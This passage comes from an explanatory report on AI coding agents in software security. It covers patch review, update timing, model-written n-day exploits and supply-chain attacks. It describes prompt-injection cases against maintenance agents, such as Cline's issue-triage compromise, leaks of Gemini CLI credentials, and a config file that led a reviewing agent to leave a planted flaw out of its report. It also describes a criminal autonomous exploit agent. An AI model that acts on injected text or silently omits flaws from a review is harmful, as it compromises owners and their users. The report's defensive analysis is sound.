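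6. Scan the change for new vulnerabilities. This catches fixes that add dangerous code. When an issue asked for stronger password protection, Llama 3.3 added a check that used MD5, an outdated method that makes stolen passwords much easier to guess. Count only findings that the old version did not have, and expect noise. In the study by Sajadi and colleagues, the scanners raised 1,440 new alerts on Llama's changes and 1,398 on the developers', almost the same number, although 135 of the first and 12 of the second were real. Look at the size of the change too. Some of the OpenHands patches left reproduction scripts and parts of other tools in the project.

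7. Have an expert review the patch along with the results of the earlier steps. The expert can catch a wrong choice of defence, such as the list of allowed protocols in Log4j, and a fragile fix that passes every test because no test knows another route to the dangerous operation. The reviewer should know the project, since the question is often what the code is supposed to do.

PatchBench gives a rough estimate of how many wrong patches the automatic checks catch. For every 1,000 tasks, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol produces 972 patches that stop the original crash. Of these, 592 also pass the variant inputs, the output comparison and the project's tests. Shen and colleagues reviewed such patches by hand and found that 7.1% still left part of the root cause in place, which would be 42 of the 592. If all the rejected patches were wrong, an owner who checked only for the crash would accept 422 wrong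 patches out of 972 (43%). Running every automatic check would reduce that share to 7%. Both percentages are high because the tasks are unusually hard, but few owners have a reference patch, so their own checks will miss more mistakes.

### Reviewers as the bottleneck

Having an agent write a patch costs much less than having an expert check it. 1Password paid $2.11 per attempt with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including the automatic tests. Assuming a careful review takes an expert one hour at $100, it costs about 40 times as much as an attempt. Spending more on the agent doesn't remove the need for review. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit per task from $5 to $25, the share of tasks the best agent solved rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

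*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of what happens when code arrives faster than people can read it. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to help double the number of changes they merged. Over the study period, the number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load about doubled.

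The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Almost all the additional review work that people did was approving changes without comment.

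The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence about security, because people undo a change when something visibly goes wrong, but a vulnerability can sit in working code for years, as Copy Fail did. The study also covers one company's code in general, not its security patches.

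Some companies have deliberately given up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." For security patches, this means stopping after the sixth step and accepting any remaining errors.

Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that it is too early to let agents merge patches freely, but he expects automated review to become necessary, preferably by a different tool from the one that wrote the code. In 90% of cases, he thought, a human reviewer might only confirm that the cross-check looked good and save their attention for the rest. However, a reviewer who sees nine good patches in a row may approve the tenth without reading it. Automated graders also missed about nine in ten of the off-by-one errors in the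 Copy Fail patches, and a person relying on the graders would have missed the same errors.

Because patches are cheap, generating several and choosing one can also save the reviewer some time. Team Atlanta had several agents patch the same flaw and asked a model to choose among the patches that passed the automatic checks. On flaws that at least one agent got wrong, the model's choices were nearly always better than the best single agent's patches, and otherwise matched them. Choosing from three candidates worked about as well as choosing from ten. At 1Password's prices, three attempts cost less than $9, and the expert still has to review only one patch.

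If experts still can't read every patch, the owner has to decide which ones get a full review. Patches to code that outsiders can reach or that runs with administrator privileges should come first, along with patches that touch many files or change only the place where the program crashed. The agent can write the others later, when someone has time to check them, because a description of a flaw is easier to keep up to date than an unread patch.

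## Choosing when to install updates

An owner who has a correct patch still has to decide when to install it. Waiting gives attackers time to exploit the known vulnerability, but installing a release within minutes of its publication risks introducing malicious code or a mistake that brings the system down. A person who updates a few programs a month can weigh these risks case by case, but a merging agent, which installs updates without asking anyone, needs a rule for when to install them.

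### How attackers learn from a patch

Anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them to see what changed. If the new version rejects file names longer than 64 characters, the old one probably mishandles long names, and an attacker can try one. When the source code is secret, the attacker has to compare the compiled programs, which is slower. A vulnerability that is already public but still open on machines without the fix is called an n-day, while one for which no fix exists yet is called a zero-day.

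In 2008, David Brumley and three colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* that software could automatically create an exploit from a patch. Their system looked for checks that the patch had added and calculated inputs that those checks would reject, because such inputs would probably trigger the flaw in the old version. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from patches distributed through Windows Update. The method did not work for every flaw, because many patches do more than add a check. Brumley and his colleagues warned that when a vendor distributes a patch gradually over a long period, the first people to receive it can attack everyone still waiting.

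Language models can handle a wider range of patches. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. One model, Mythos Preview, turned 14 of them into proofs of concept, 13 within 40 minutes. It wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes its source code as it works, so the fixes had been public for a median of 19 days before users could install them.

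The researchers also tried 21 patches for the Windows kernel, for which they had no source code. Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched system through 18 of the flaws and gained full control through eight, at about $2,000 each. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, so a real attack would also have to get past the browser's other defences. In both cases, an attacker would still have to find targets.

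Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a criminal system that finds its own targets. Google named the system exploit_agent after finding it on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, the system ran day and night, compared popular website software before and after each fix, wrote an attack and launched it at sites still running the old version. No person approved the individual steps. The server also held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google does not give the number of victims or show that the system's own exploits obtained the data.

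Such tools also make mistakes. Google reports that they generate traffic investigators can recognise, and that attackers have had to deal with invented details and targets. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. If he is right, ordinary updating still works against most of these attacks, but owners have less time to install the updates.

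### How soon attacks begin

When attackers exploit a flaw, they often start within days of its disclosure. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the third quarter of 2026. Exploitation began three days after disclosure on average, and within a week in 71% of cases (Help Net Security, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited on internet-facing servers between late 2024 and mid-2026. The first attack came within a day of publication for 36% of them, and within a week for another 27%. Even if every fix had come out on the day of publication, an owner who always waited a week to install it would have been open to the first attacks in 63% of these cases.

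Delays look much longer in other counts. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives a median of 80 days between a CVE's publication and its entry in VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, down from 120 days in 2025. That list includes flaws that attackers first exploited months or years after publication, and a count that averages three days can include few of those. Garrity also found that about 200 flaws joined the list within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in earlier periods, so his data show no surge in early attacks up to June.

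Google's data look somewhat worse. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google suggests that most of the growth comes from n-days and that AI tools may be the reason. Rapid7 found that AI played a working part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked.

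All these delays are for flaws that attackers exploited. Google had seen attacks on 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, and the same share was on the KEV list, so an owner could wait a month to patch most flaws without harm, but it is hard to know which ones. Owners do not seem to rush to patch even the dangerous flaws. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that known exploited vulnerabilities take a median of 87 days to patch.

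Installing updates quickly cannot prevent attacks that happen before a fix is released. PHP2Shell is a pair of vulnerabilities in PHP that let a stranger run code on a web server. The security company Wiz found the first on 19 August 2026 with the help of AI models and reported both on 24 August. PHP's developers acknowledged the reports four weeks later and planned to release the fix on 22 October. According to Willison (2026), the CVE numbers leaked on 20 October, and one of the firms that had reported the flaws then published a video of its exploit by mistake. The developers brought the release forward by a day.

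The security company Hacktron relays Amazon's finding that an Amazon honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks, logged an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix and the public disclosure. Amazon says it is unclear how the attacker got the details so early. Even an agent that installed the fix immediately would have been four days too late to stop that attempt. Restricting who could reach PHP over the network could have helped. The successful attacks that a vendor has confirmed targeted firewall management pages that run PHP and that their owners had left reachable from the internet.

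Updating quickly still mattered for the attacks that followed. Attackers have to adjust PHP2Shell exploits to each target, and Hacktron describes widespread attempts but few confirmed successes, so most owners who updated in the first days were probably in time. The number of exposed machines fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine at the end of it.

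In early August, developers fixed a chain of four flaws in Plex Media Server, which many people run at home. The known attacks began on 17 October, a day after a researcher published a write-up, so waiting a month to install the update would have been harmless. Attackers had over two months to find the flaws by comparing the old and new versions, and apparently nobody did, although that may change as systems like exploit_agent become common.

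### Cooldowns and malicious releases

The usual defence against malicious releases is a cooldown, in the hope that someone discovers anything bad before the waiting time is up.

In *We Should All Be Using Dependency Cooldowns* (2025), the security engineer William Woodruff estimated how long the malicious releases in ten well-known supply-chain attacks were available. Eight were available for less than a week, and most of those for less than a day. A seven-day cooldown would have protected users from these eight attacks, and a 14-day cooldown from nine. The exception was the compression library xz, where an attacker spent years gaining the maintainer's trust and then hid a back door that went unnoticed for about five weeks. The sample is small and can include only attacks that somebody discovered.

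In August 2026, attackers published malware through array ref, a package written in Rust that many other programs use. Willison passes on a warning from the security team of Rust's package registry that attackers invite maintainers to video calls about a job or project, then get them to install something, such as a supposedly missing audio codec, or paste a command into their computer. The attackers can then take over the maintainer's account and publish under a trusted name. Memory safety, the main reason for choosing Rust, doesn't prevent such attacks. Willison thinks cooldowns, which delay the installation of new releases, are probably the best defence available, assuming "someone else" will notice the attack.

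One objection to that assumption is that if everyone waits seven days, nobody will install the release and notice the malware during that time, so everyone will get it on the eighth. Woodruff replies that security companies catch most of these attacks by scanning new releases automatically, and they have a commercial reason to be first. Given enough time, they can find the malware before anyone is infected. This seems right for crude malware, but the argument is weaker for a careful attack like the one on xz. The engineer Andres Freund discovered that attack after he had installed the bad version and noticed that remote logins on his test machine took half a second too long.

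An attacker can also write code that stays inactive until the usual cooldown has passed. A scanner that analyses the code may still detect it, but one that runs the program and monitors its behaviour probably won't. A language model that can compare versions to find what a patch fixed can also find what a malicious release added. If registries or large companies paid for such a check on every release of a popular package, cooldowns would depend less on early users being compromised first.

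### Faulty releases and staged rollout

A mistake in an update can do as much damage as an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a new data file to its Falcon software, which runs inside the Windows kernel on its customers' machines. The file made Falcon try to read 21 values when the program supplied only 20, so it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. Staff had to repair many of them one at a time because they no longer started properly.

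CrowdStrike's customers could choose to stay a version or two behind on the main program, but that setting did not apply to these data files. CrowdStrike sent the files to everyone at once to protect them from new attacks as soon as possible. It has since introduced staged rollout, which means sending an update to a small share of machines first and continuing only if they keep working. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

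An owner with many servers can do the same. An agent that updates 500 of them might start with five, wait an hour, update 50 more, wait three hours, and then do the rest, which delays most of the machines by four hours. Stages that last for days are harder to justify when a fix is urgent. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished its eight Windows exploits well before then. Brumley and his colleagues warned about this danger in 2008.

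Staged rollout is good at catching crashes because a crashed machine is easy to notice. It is much worse at catching malicious code, which usually leaves the machine working.

### A worked comparison

As an invented example, suppose attackers have a 0.2% chance on any one day of exploiting a known vulnerability in a given system, and the release that fixes it has a 0.01% chance of being malicious. Even if somebody always catches a malicious release within a week, waiting seven days to install the fix carries a risk of 1 − 0.998^7, or about 1.4%, which is about 140 times the risk of installing it at once.

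This comparison assumes that a break-in through the vulnerability and one through the malicious release do equal damage. Waiting would make sense only if the malicious release did at least 140 times as much damage. If the damage is equal, waiting breaks even only when the daily risk is about 0.0014%, or one in 70,000.

Accidental faults in updates add a little to the case for waiting. Suppose 1% of releases break something, a breakage does a fiftieth as much harm as a break-in, and waiting a week avoids 80% of breakages. Avoiding them is then worth as much as avoiding a 0.016% chance of a break-in (1% × 1/50 × 80%), which brings the total benefit of waiting to 0.026%, still far below 1.4%.

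The result is different for a vulnerability picked at random. If we use Google's 0.23% as the chance that attackers exploit it anywhere, and assume a 10% chance that they then reach this particular system in the first week, waiting a week adds a risk of 0.023%, almost exactly as much as it removes. Whether to wait therefore depends mostly on how urgent the particular flaw is, and an owner who patches every CVE immediately gains little over one who waits a week for the ordinary ones.

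If a release fixes no vulnerability, waiting to install it is safer, because the delay postpones no security fix. The benefit is small for one release but adds up over many. An agent that installs 500 such releases a year as soon as they are published has a 4.9% chance of installing at least one malicious one. If a cooldown stops eight in ten malicious releases, as in Woodruff's sample, the chance falls to about 1%.

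However, some releases contain unannounced security fixes, which the cooldown delays. If more than about one ordinary release in 140 fixed a flaw with that same 0.2% daily risk, the cooldown would do more harm than good on the malicious-release figures alone. Such a high daily risk is unlikely while nobody knows about the flaw, but it becomes more plausible if attackers use models to read every new version of popular software.

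### What a language model adds to a rule-based updater

Much of the work of choosing when to install updates can be done without an agent. Dependabot, the updater built into the code-hosting site GitHub, compares a project's list of packages with the published versions and with a database of vulnerabilities. When it finds a newer or safer version, it proposes a change to the version number, and the project's tests run on the result. A project can set a cooldown, or waiting period, for ordinary updates. Dependabot does not apply it to security updates, which is consistent with the calculation's result for urgent flaws.

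Studies suggest that such tools help. Samim Mirhosseini and Chris Parnin (2017) examined 7,470 JavaScript projects and found that those with an automatic updater upgraded their packages 1.6 times as often as those without any tool. Projects that install an updater may also be better run in other ways, so this figure probably overstates the tool's effect. Developers in that study merged only about a third of the proposed updates, partly because there were so many. Mahmoud Alfadel and colleagues (2021) looked only at Dependabot's security updates in 2,904 projects and found that developers merged 65% of them, often within a day.

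Runzhi He and colleagues (2023) found that projects kept their packages more up to date after adopting Dependabot, but that Dependabot rarely had enough data to show developers whether an update was likely to break their code. They also found that 11.3% of the projects they studied had switched to something else. An updater that only changes version numbers can't fix the code when a test fails, so the update waits for a person.

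A language model can try to repair the code that an update broke. *Byam* (Reyes et al., 2025) tested five models on Java projects that no longer compiled after an update. The best one, OpenAI's o3-mini, fixed 78% of the errors but got only 27% of the projects to compile. Current agents very likely do better, because these models are old and had no tools. But a repaired project can compile and still behave wrongly, and a reviewer has to read the rewritten code, whereas Dependabot would have changed only a version number. Maintainers can often spare owners these repairs by releasing a fix for older versions too. PHP's developers released the October fix for four version lines, so a site on PHP 8.2 could get it without moving to 8.5.

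A model's other job is to judge how urgent an update is. CISA's June directive sorts vulnerabilities by four criteria, which FedRAMP (2026) lists as public exposure, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attack can be automated, and how much control the attacker gains. The shortest deadline is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. A simple program can check the KEV list, but finding out whether outsiders can reach the faulty code in a particular system takes more work. A model given the advisory, the patch and a list of running services might do it in minutes.

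An AI agent could also install a security fix before the vulnerability has a CVE. The maintainer of the file-transfer tool rclone reported in August that GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a CVE, up from two or three days, so he releases fixes without one. An updater that waits for the CVE treats such a fix as an ordinary release, but a model that reads the code change can recognise it as a security fix, much as exploit_agent does for attackers.

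Vendors' forecasts of which flaws will be exploited are a poor guide to which updates to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws that Xiao and colleagues tested as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of these 14. The ratings may still be right about which flaws attackers will choose to exploit, since most of the 13 proofs of concept only crashed the machine. A model's skill at writing exploits also doesn't show that it would rank updates better than CISA's four criteria, which take almost no effort to apply.

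Reading the advisory also matters because installing a newer version doesn't always fix the vulnerability. Hacktron describes how the Linux distribution Alpine patched its GitLab server, which holds its source code. Its staff first installed version 19.3.4 by mistake, when the fix was in 19.3.5, and attackers targeted the server on 20 and 21 October. Alpine then upgraded to 19.3.6 but was still vulnerable, because the fix was a change to the programming language Ruby that GitLab applies only in its official packages, and Alpine used standard Ruby. A rule that compared version numbers would have counted the second upgrade as a success. An agent might have caught the problem by reading how GitLab ships the fix, or better, by testing whether the attack still worked on a copy of the server.

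### Malicious releases that pose as security fixes

If security fixes skip the cooldown, attackers have a reason to call their malware a security fix. In December 2023, the security company Wordfence reported emails that warned WordPress site owners about a serious but nonexistent vulnerability and offered a patch that installed a back door. Earlier that year, attackers with stolen GitHub credentials disguised their changes to hundreds of projects as Dependabot updates.

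The day before PHP's October release would have been a good time for such an attack, because two real CVE numbers were circulating with the wrong release time and the wrong severity score, and thousands of administrators were looking for a fix that did not exist yet. According to Hindustan Times, people instead posted hundreds of supposed exploits in the following days that did not work, most of them probably written with AI, and security teams had to test them.

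An updater should therefore treat a release as urgent only when someone other than its publisher says it is. An attacker who controls a maintainer's account can write "critical security fix" in the release notes, but cannot easily get the same claim into a database whose staff review each entry, a Linux distributor's notice, or a report from whoever found the vulnerability. When the CVE is published weeks late, the finder's report may be the only one of these sources available.

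Before an update is installed, the change itself should also be checked to confirm that it matches its description and does little else. A fix for a faulty length check should not need to contact a new server or add a script that runs during installation. A model can make this comparison quickly, but the release may contain a prompt injection, so the model that reads it should not be able to install anything.

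At the earlier daily risk of 0.2%, delaying an update by an hour for these checks adds about 0.008% risk. That is about the same as the 0.01% chance that an ordinary release is malicious, so the checks are hardly worth an hour's delay when several independent sources have already confirmed the fix. If an unexpected emergency release has a 1% chance of being malicious, the checks justify a delay of far more than an hour. During that time, the owner can often switch off the affected feature or block outside access to it.

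## Limiting attacks that go through the agent

An agent that reads release notes to decide whether an update is urgent also reads anything an attacker has written in them. Most attacks on software exploit a flaw in its code, but this kind, called prompt injection, only requires the agent to act on the attacker's text. Nobody has found a dependable way to make a model ignore such text, so the limits that work best restrict what the agent reads and what it can access.

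### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model takes in everything as one text. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a session with an agent as a document that keeps growing. The software adds the owner's request, then the output of each tool the agent uses, and the model writes what should come next. If the owner asks about the newest bug report, the report goes into the same document as the question. The software can add a note that the report is for information only, but the model interprets that note like any other text and may still follow an instruction inside the report.

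Databases once had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could become part of a database command. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have such a fix, because a model does not firmly distinguish commands from data. AI companies train their models to prioritize the owner's instructions. This makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not prevent them all.

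Newer models do resist better. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on live but temporary GitHub projects, using agents that review proposed code changes and sort bug reports, and ran each attack five times. Attacks placed in a bug report or in the description of a change failed completely against six of nine models. Other attacks used a configuration file, which the agent's software loads as guidance from the project's owner. A stranger can include such a file in a proposed change, and the agent then reads the stranger's instructions as the owner's. This worked against every model except Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

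Their resistance is encouraging, but five failed attacks in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. Stronger models released since then may resist more. But an attacker can easily try new wording, and the owner needs the model to refuse every time.

Agents that maintain software are vulnerable to these attacks because strangers write much of what they read, including bug reports, web pages and the documentation inside packages. Server logs can also contain text from strangers, since a web server usually records the address each visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request. These agents also hold credentials, which they need to change code or restart a service.

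Many projects have set up agents in this way. In September 2026 Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 GitHub workflow files that used Claude's coding agent, 2,200 that used OpenAI's and 1,600 that used Google's. A workflow is a list of steps that GitHub runs automatically when, for example, somebody opens a bug report. Wang, Hou and colleagues examined 13,392 workflows that used AI and judged 496 of them (3.7%) exploitable (*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, 2026). In 86.5% of the exploitable workflows, an attacker's text could arrive in the title or body of a bug report.

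Wang and colleagues reached that figure by analysing the workflows' code and reviewing the results by hand, so it doesn't show how many of the 496 have been used in attacks. Most of the 496 didn't involve agents in the strict sense. In 79%, a workflow queried a model through GitHub's AI Inference service, and in most of the 496, an ordinary script then acted on a model's answer.

### The entry points an agent adds

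An attacker can attack an agent through the text it reads, its tools and connectors, its stored credentials, its program and updates, or the company that runs the model. The release compromise at Cline, which makes a popular coding agent, is the best-documented attack that probably began with text that an agent read.

In December 2025, Cline's developers had Claude sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by opening a report, and the agent could run commands on its host machine. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the agent could read Cline's code and write to bug reports but could not change the code. However, GitHub lets all of a project's workflows share a cache of files, and Cline's nightly release process used files from that cache. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore plant altered files in the cache and steal the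 credentials Cline used to publish its software.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company, but it responded only when he published his findings on 9 February (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). Cline removed the agent within half an hour, but while replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used that credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent.

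This version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads, although some may have come from automated systems. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw only a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline found no stolen user data and no malicious code. The attacker chose this limited release and could have used the same credential to publish a far more harmful one.

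The attacker probably came in through the agent. Khan saw signs of tampering in the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, but could not establish how it had started. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) includes a series of test bug reports that an attacker opened and closed on 31 January, which is consistent with entry through the agent. Several limits would have blocked this route. By default, Claude's GitHub software runs only for people with permission to change the project, but Cline had switched that restriction off. Denying the agent a command line or keeping the release process away from the shared cache would also have blocked the attack.

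Tools can be dangerous even when each one looks harmless. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) describes an agent that sorted bug reports for Google's Gemini CLI project. Three of its four permitted commands let it view, edit and comment on reports. But its working environment held credentials for the project, the Gemini service and Google Cloud, and anything the agent wrote in a report was public. Daelman's company, Aikido, used a private copy with test credentials to show that an attacker could make the agent publish the credentials. Nothing was lost, and Google fixed the problem within four days. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's environment would have prevented such a leak without taking away any of its tools.

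The software that supports an agent can also have ordinary security flaws. *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes one in the software behind its coding assistant, Amazon Q. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. Opening unfamiliar projects only on an isolated machine without cloud credentials would have limited what those commands could do.

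Stored credentials are the main concern with OpenClaw, which runs on a person's own computer and connects to their mail, chat and other services. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly had found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. A misconfigured page gave outsiders every credential the agent used, along with months of private messages. O'Reilly showed what attackers could take but did not report a particular theft. Requiring a login, or making the page reachable only from the owner's network, would have kept outsiders out regardless of how the language model behaves.

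In July 2025 an attacker instead altered the agent's own program. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used a build-system credential with overly broad permissions to add code to Amazon Q's public source code, and AWS's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the code was meant to make the agent erase the user's machine and cloud resources. The code did nothing because it contained a syntax error. Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, relays speculation that a working version could have endangered a million developers. The attack would have failed if the credential could not change the source code, or if a person had read the change before release.

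None of these attacks went through a model provider, although the provider receives everything the agent sends and an intruder there could alter the answers of many agents at once. The nearest case is the compromise of LiteLLM, a program that passes agents' requests to models from different companies. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, describes it as one effect of a larger attack and notes that LiteLLM releases resumed after an audit by the security firm Mandiant. An owner can limit the damage from such a compromise by keeping unrelated credentials off the machine that runs the program.

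### When older security tools became the way in

The larger attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. It follows fixed rules, without a language model choosing its actions. In late February 2026 attackers stole a privileged credential from Trivy's automated build system, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Aqua, which develops Trivy, replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of its GitHub add-on to their own code.

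The altered add-on collected credentials from the machine before running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. Moving the labels also defeated one use of a cooldown, because a project that had relied on the same version for a year received new code under the old version number. Specifying the exact code by its cryptographic fingerprint would have prevented this. A one-day cooldown would have protected users from the malicious Trivy program itself, which was available for about three hours.

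The European Commission was one of the victims and received the malicious version through its normal updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports that the attackers obtained a key that also gave control over other Commission cloud accounts. They took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the websites of up to 71 clients, including names, email addresses and the content of some emails. The first alerts came five days after the theft of the key. A key with narrower permissions would have reduced the loss even if the Commission had installed the same malicious version.

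Aqua's commercial products were apparently unaffected. Aqua builds them on separate systems with separate credentials, and adopts changes from the free version only after a delay and a review. This is Aqua's own account, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is a practical example of combining isolation with a cooldown.

Attackers can also get in through security equipment without compromising an update. Krebs on Security describes an attacker who broke into more than 600 FortiGate security appliances in at least 55 countries within five weeks by finding control pages open to the internet and guessing weak passwords. AI services helped a person of limited skill do this on a large scale, but the appliances did not contain agents. The attacker moved on to easier targets when defences were better.

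The closest older parallel to prompt injection is a flaw in antivirus software. In 2016 Google's Tavis Ormandy showed that sending a file to a machine with Symantec's antivirus could be enough to take it over, because the scanner opened untrusted files with high privileges. Agents also read untrusted material while holding privileges that the people who wrote it lack. Symantec could fix its code so that the scanner handled that file safely every time, but retraining an agent's model against one attack leaves some chance that another wording will work.

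An agent can also do more on an attacker's behalf than a scanner designed for one job. The attacker doesn't need it to run a command. In one test by Isbarov and colleagues, a proposed change contained a deliberate security flaw and a configuration file that excluded such flaws from the reviewer's task. Claude reported only unrelated problems, although it found the flaw when the file was absent. A log of the agent's actions would show nothing unusual, because the harm came from the review omitting the flaw.

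These incidents also involved mistakes that attackers have exploited for decades. The credentials at Amazon, Cline and the Commission all gave more access than necessary, and both Cline and Aqua failed to replace all of their stolen credentials. The agent at Cline mainly made the attack easier to start, since writing a bug report takes much less effort than getting a malicious change accepted.

### Dangerous combinations

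In June 2025, Simon Willison proposed a test he called the lethal trifecta. An agent is in danger of leaking secrets if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these makes theft much harder. The Gemini agent met all three conditions because it held credentials, read strangers' bug reports and could write in public.

It is hard to block all of an agent's communication with the outside. *Agentic AI and Security* points out that even loading a picture can send data to an attacker, because the request for the picture can contain the data. For an agent that maintains software, removing its access to secrets is often simpler than finding every way data could leave.

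In October 2025 Meta suggested a broader test, the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions. Meta's version covers attacks that damage a system without stealing anything, such as the one planned for Amazon Q's users.

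The Cline case shows how hard it can be to apply either test. The agent read untrusted text and could run commands, but its list of permissions gave little sign that it could reach a sensitive system. Someone could have counted only two of the three properties and allowed it to run. The agent had the third because it shared a cache with the release process, which Cline's developers had apparently not considered. The rule also doesn't cover failures like that of the reviewer that overlooked a flaw, since an agent can give bad advice without access to any secret. Passing the test is therefore better treated as a minimum than as proof of safety.

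The NCSC assumes that some attacks will succeed. It recommends ordinary technical barriers around the model, particularly when it reads text from outsiders, and monitoring for suspicious behaviour. If an owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the NCSC suggests that the task may not suit a language model. After the Trivy attack, CERT-EU recommended removing unused credentials, giving the remaining ones only the permissions they need, and watching for unexpected connections to outside servers. These recommendations concern build systems in general, but they fit agents well.

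### Limits from strongest to weakest

Isbarov and colleagues measured how several limits affected nine attacks on agents that review proposed changes. They also tested whether the agents could still complete five ordinary reviews.

| Limit | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews still completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Review only changes from trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
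| Remove text files that can carry instructions | 3 | 4 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Do not leave the GitHub credential on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Combine the file, tool and credential limits | 2 | 4 |
| Add trusted authors to that combination | 0 | 3 |

The test included only five ordinary reviews, so it gives only a rough measure of how much each limit hinders them. The results for attacks also depend on which attacks were selected. Trusting only certain contributors stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, but it would not stop a malicious file already accepted into the project.

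The strongest protection against prompt injection is to use a fixed rule instead of an agent wherever one will do. A form that asks people to choose "bug" or "question" can sort many reports without a model reading them, and Dependabot can propose most updates. Cline removed its sorting agents entirely after the attack. However, a rule can't understand an unusual report. Rule-based tools also need protection, as Trivy shows, but an attacker could not have taken over Trivy by writing instructions in a file it scanned.

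If a rule is not enough, the next best limit is to give the agent no untrusted input. On GitHub this usually means running it only for people who already have permission to change the project. Wang and colleagues found that only 21 of 1,033 AI add-ons for GitHub workflows had an explicit setting for who may start them. They also examined 881 workflows in which outside text could reach a model and, through it, something sensitive. Effective guards protected 41% of these workflows, but the workflow's author had added a guard in only 6.4%. Most of the protection came from the add-ons, so a safe default there helps far more projects than a warning in the documentation.

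An open-source project gives up a lot by refusing input from outsiders, because handling their reports and changes is often why it wants an agent. An agent that operates servers can't diagnose them without information from their logs. An ordinary program can extract times, error codes and counts from the logs and pass only those to the agent. An attacker cannot fit an instruction into an error code, but the agent loses details that might explain a fault.

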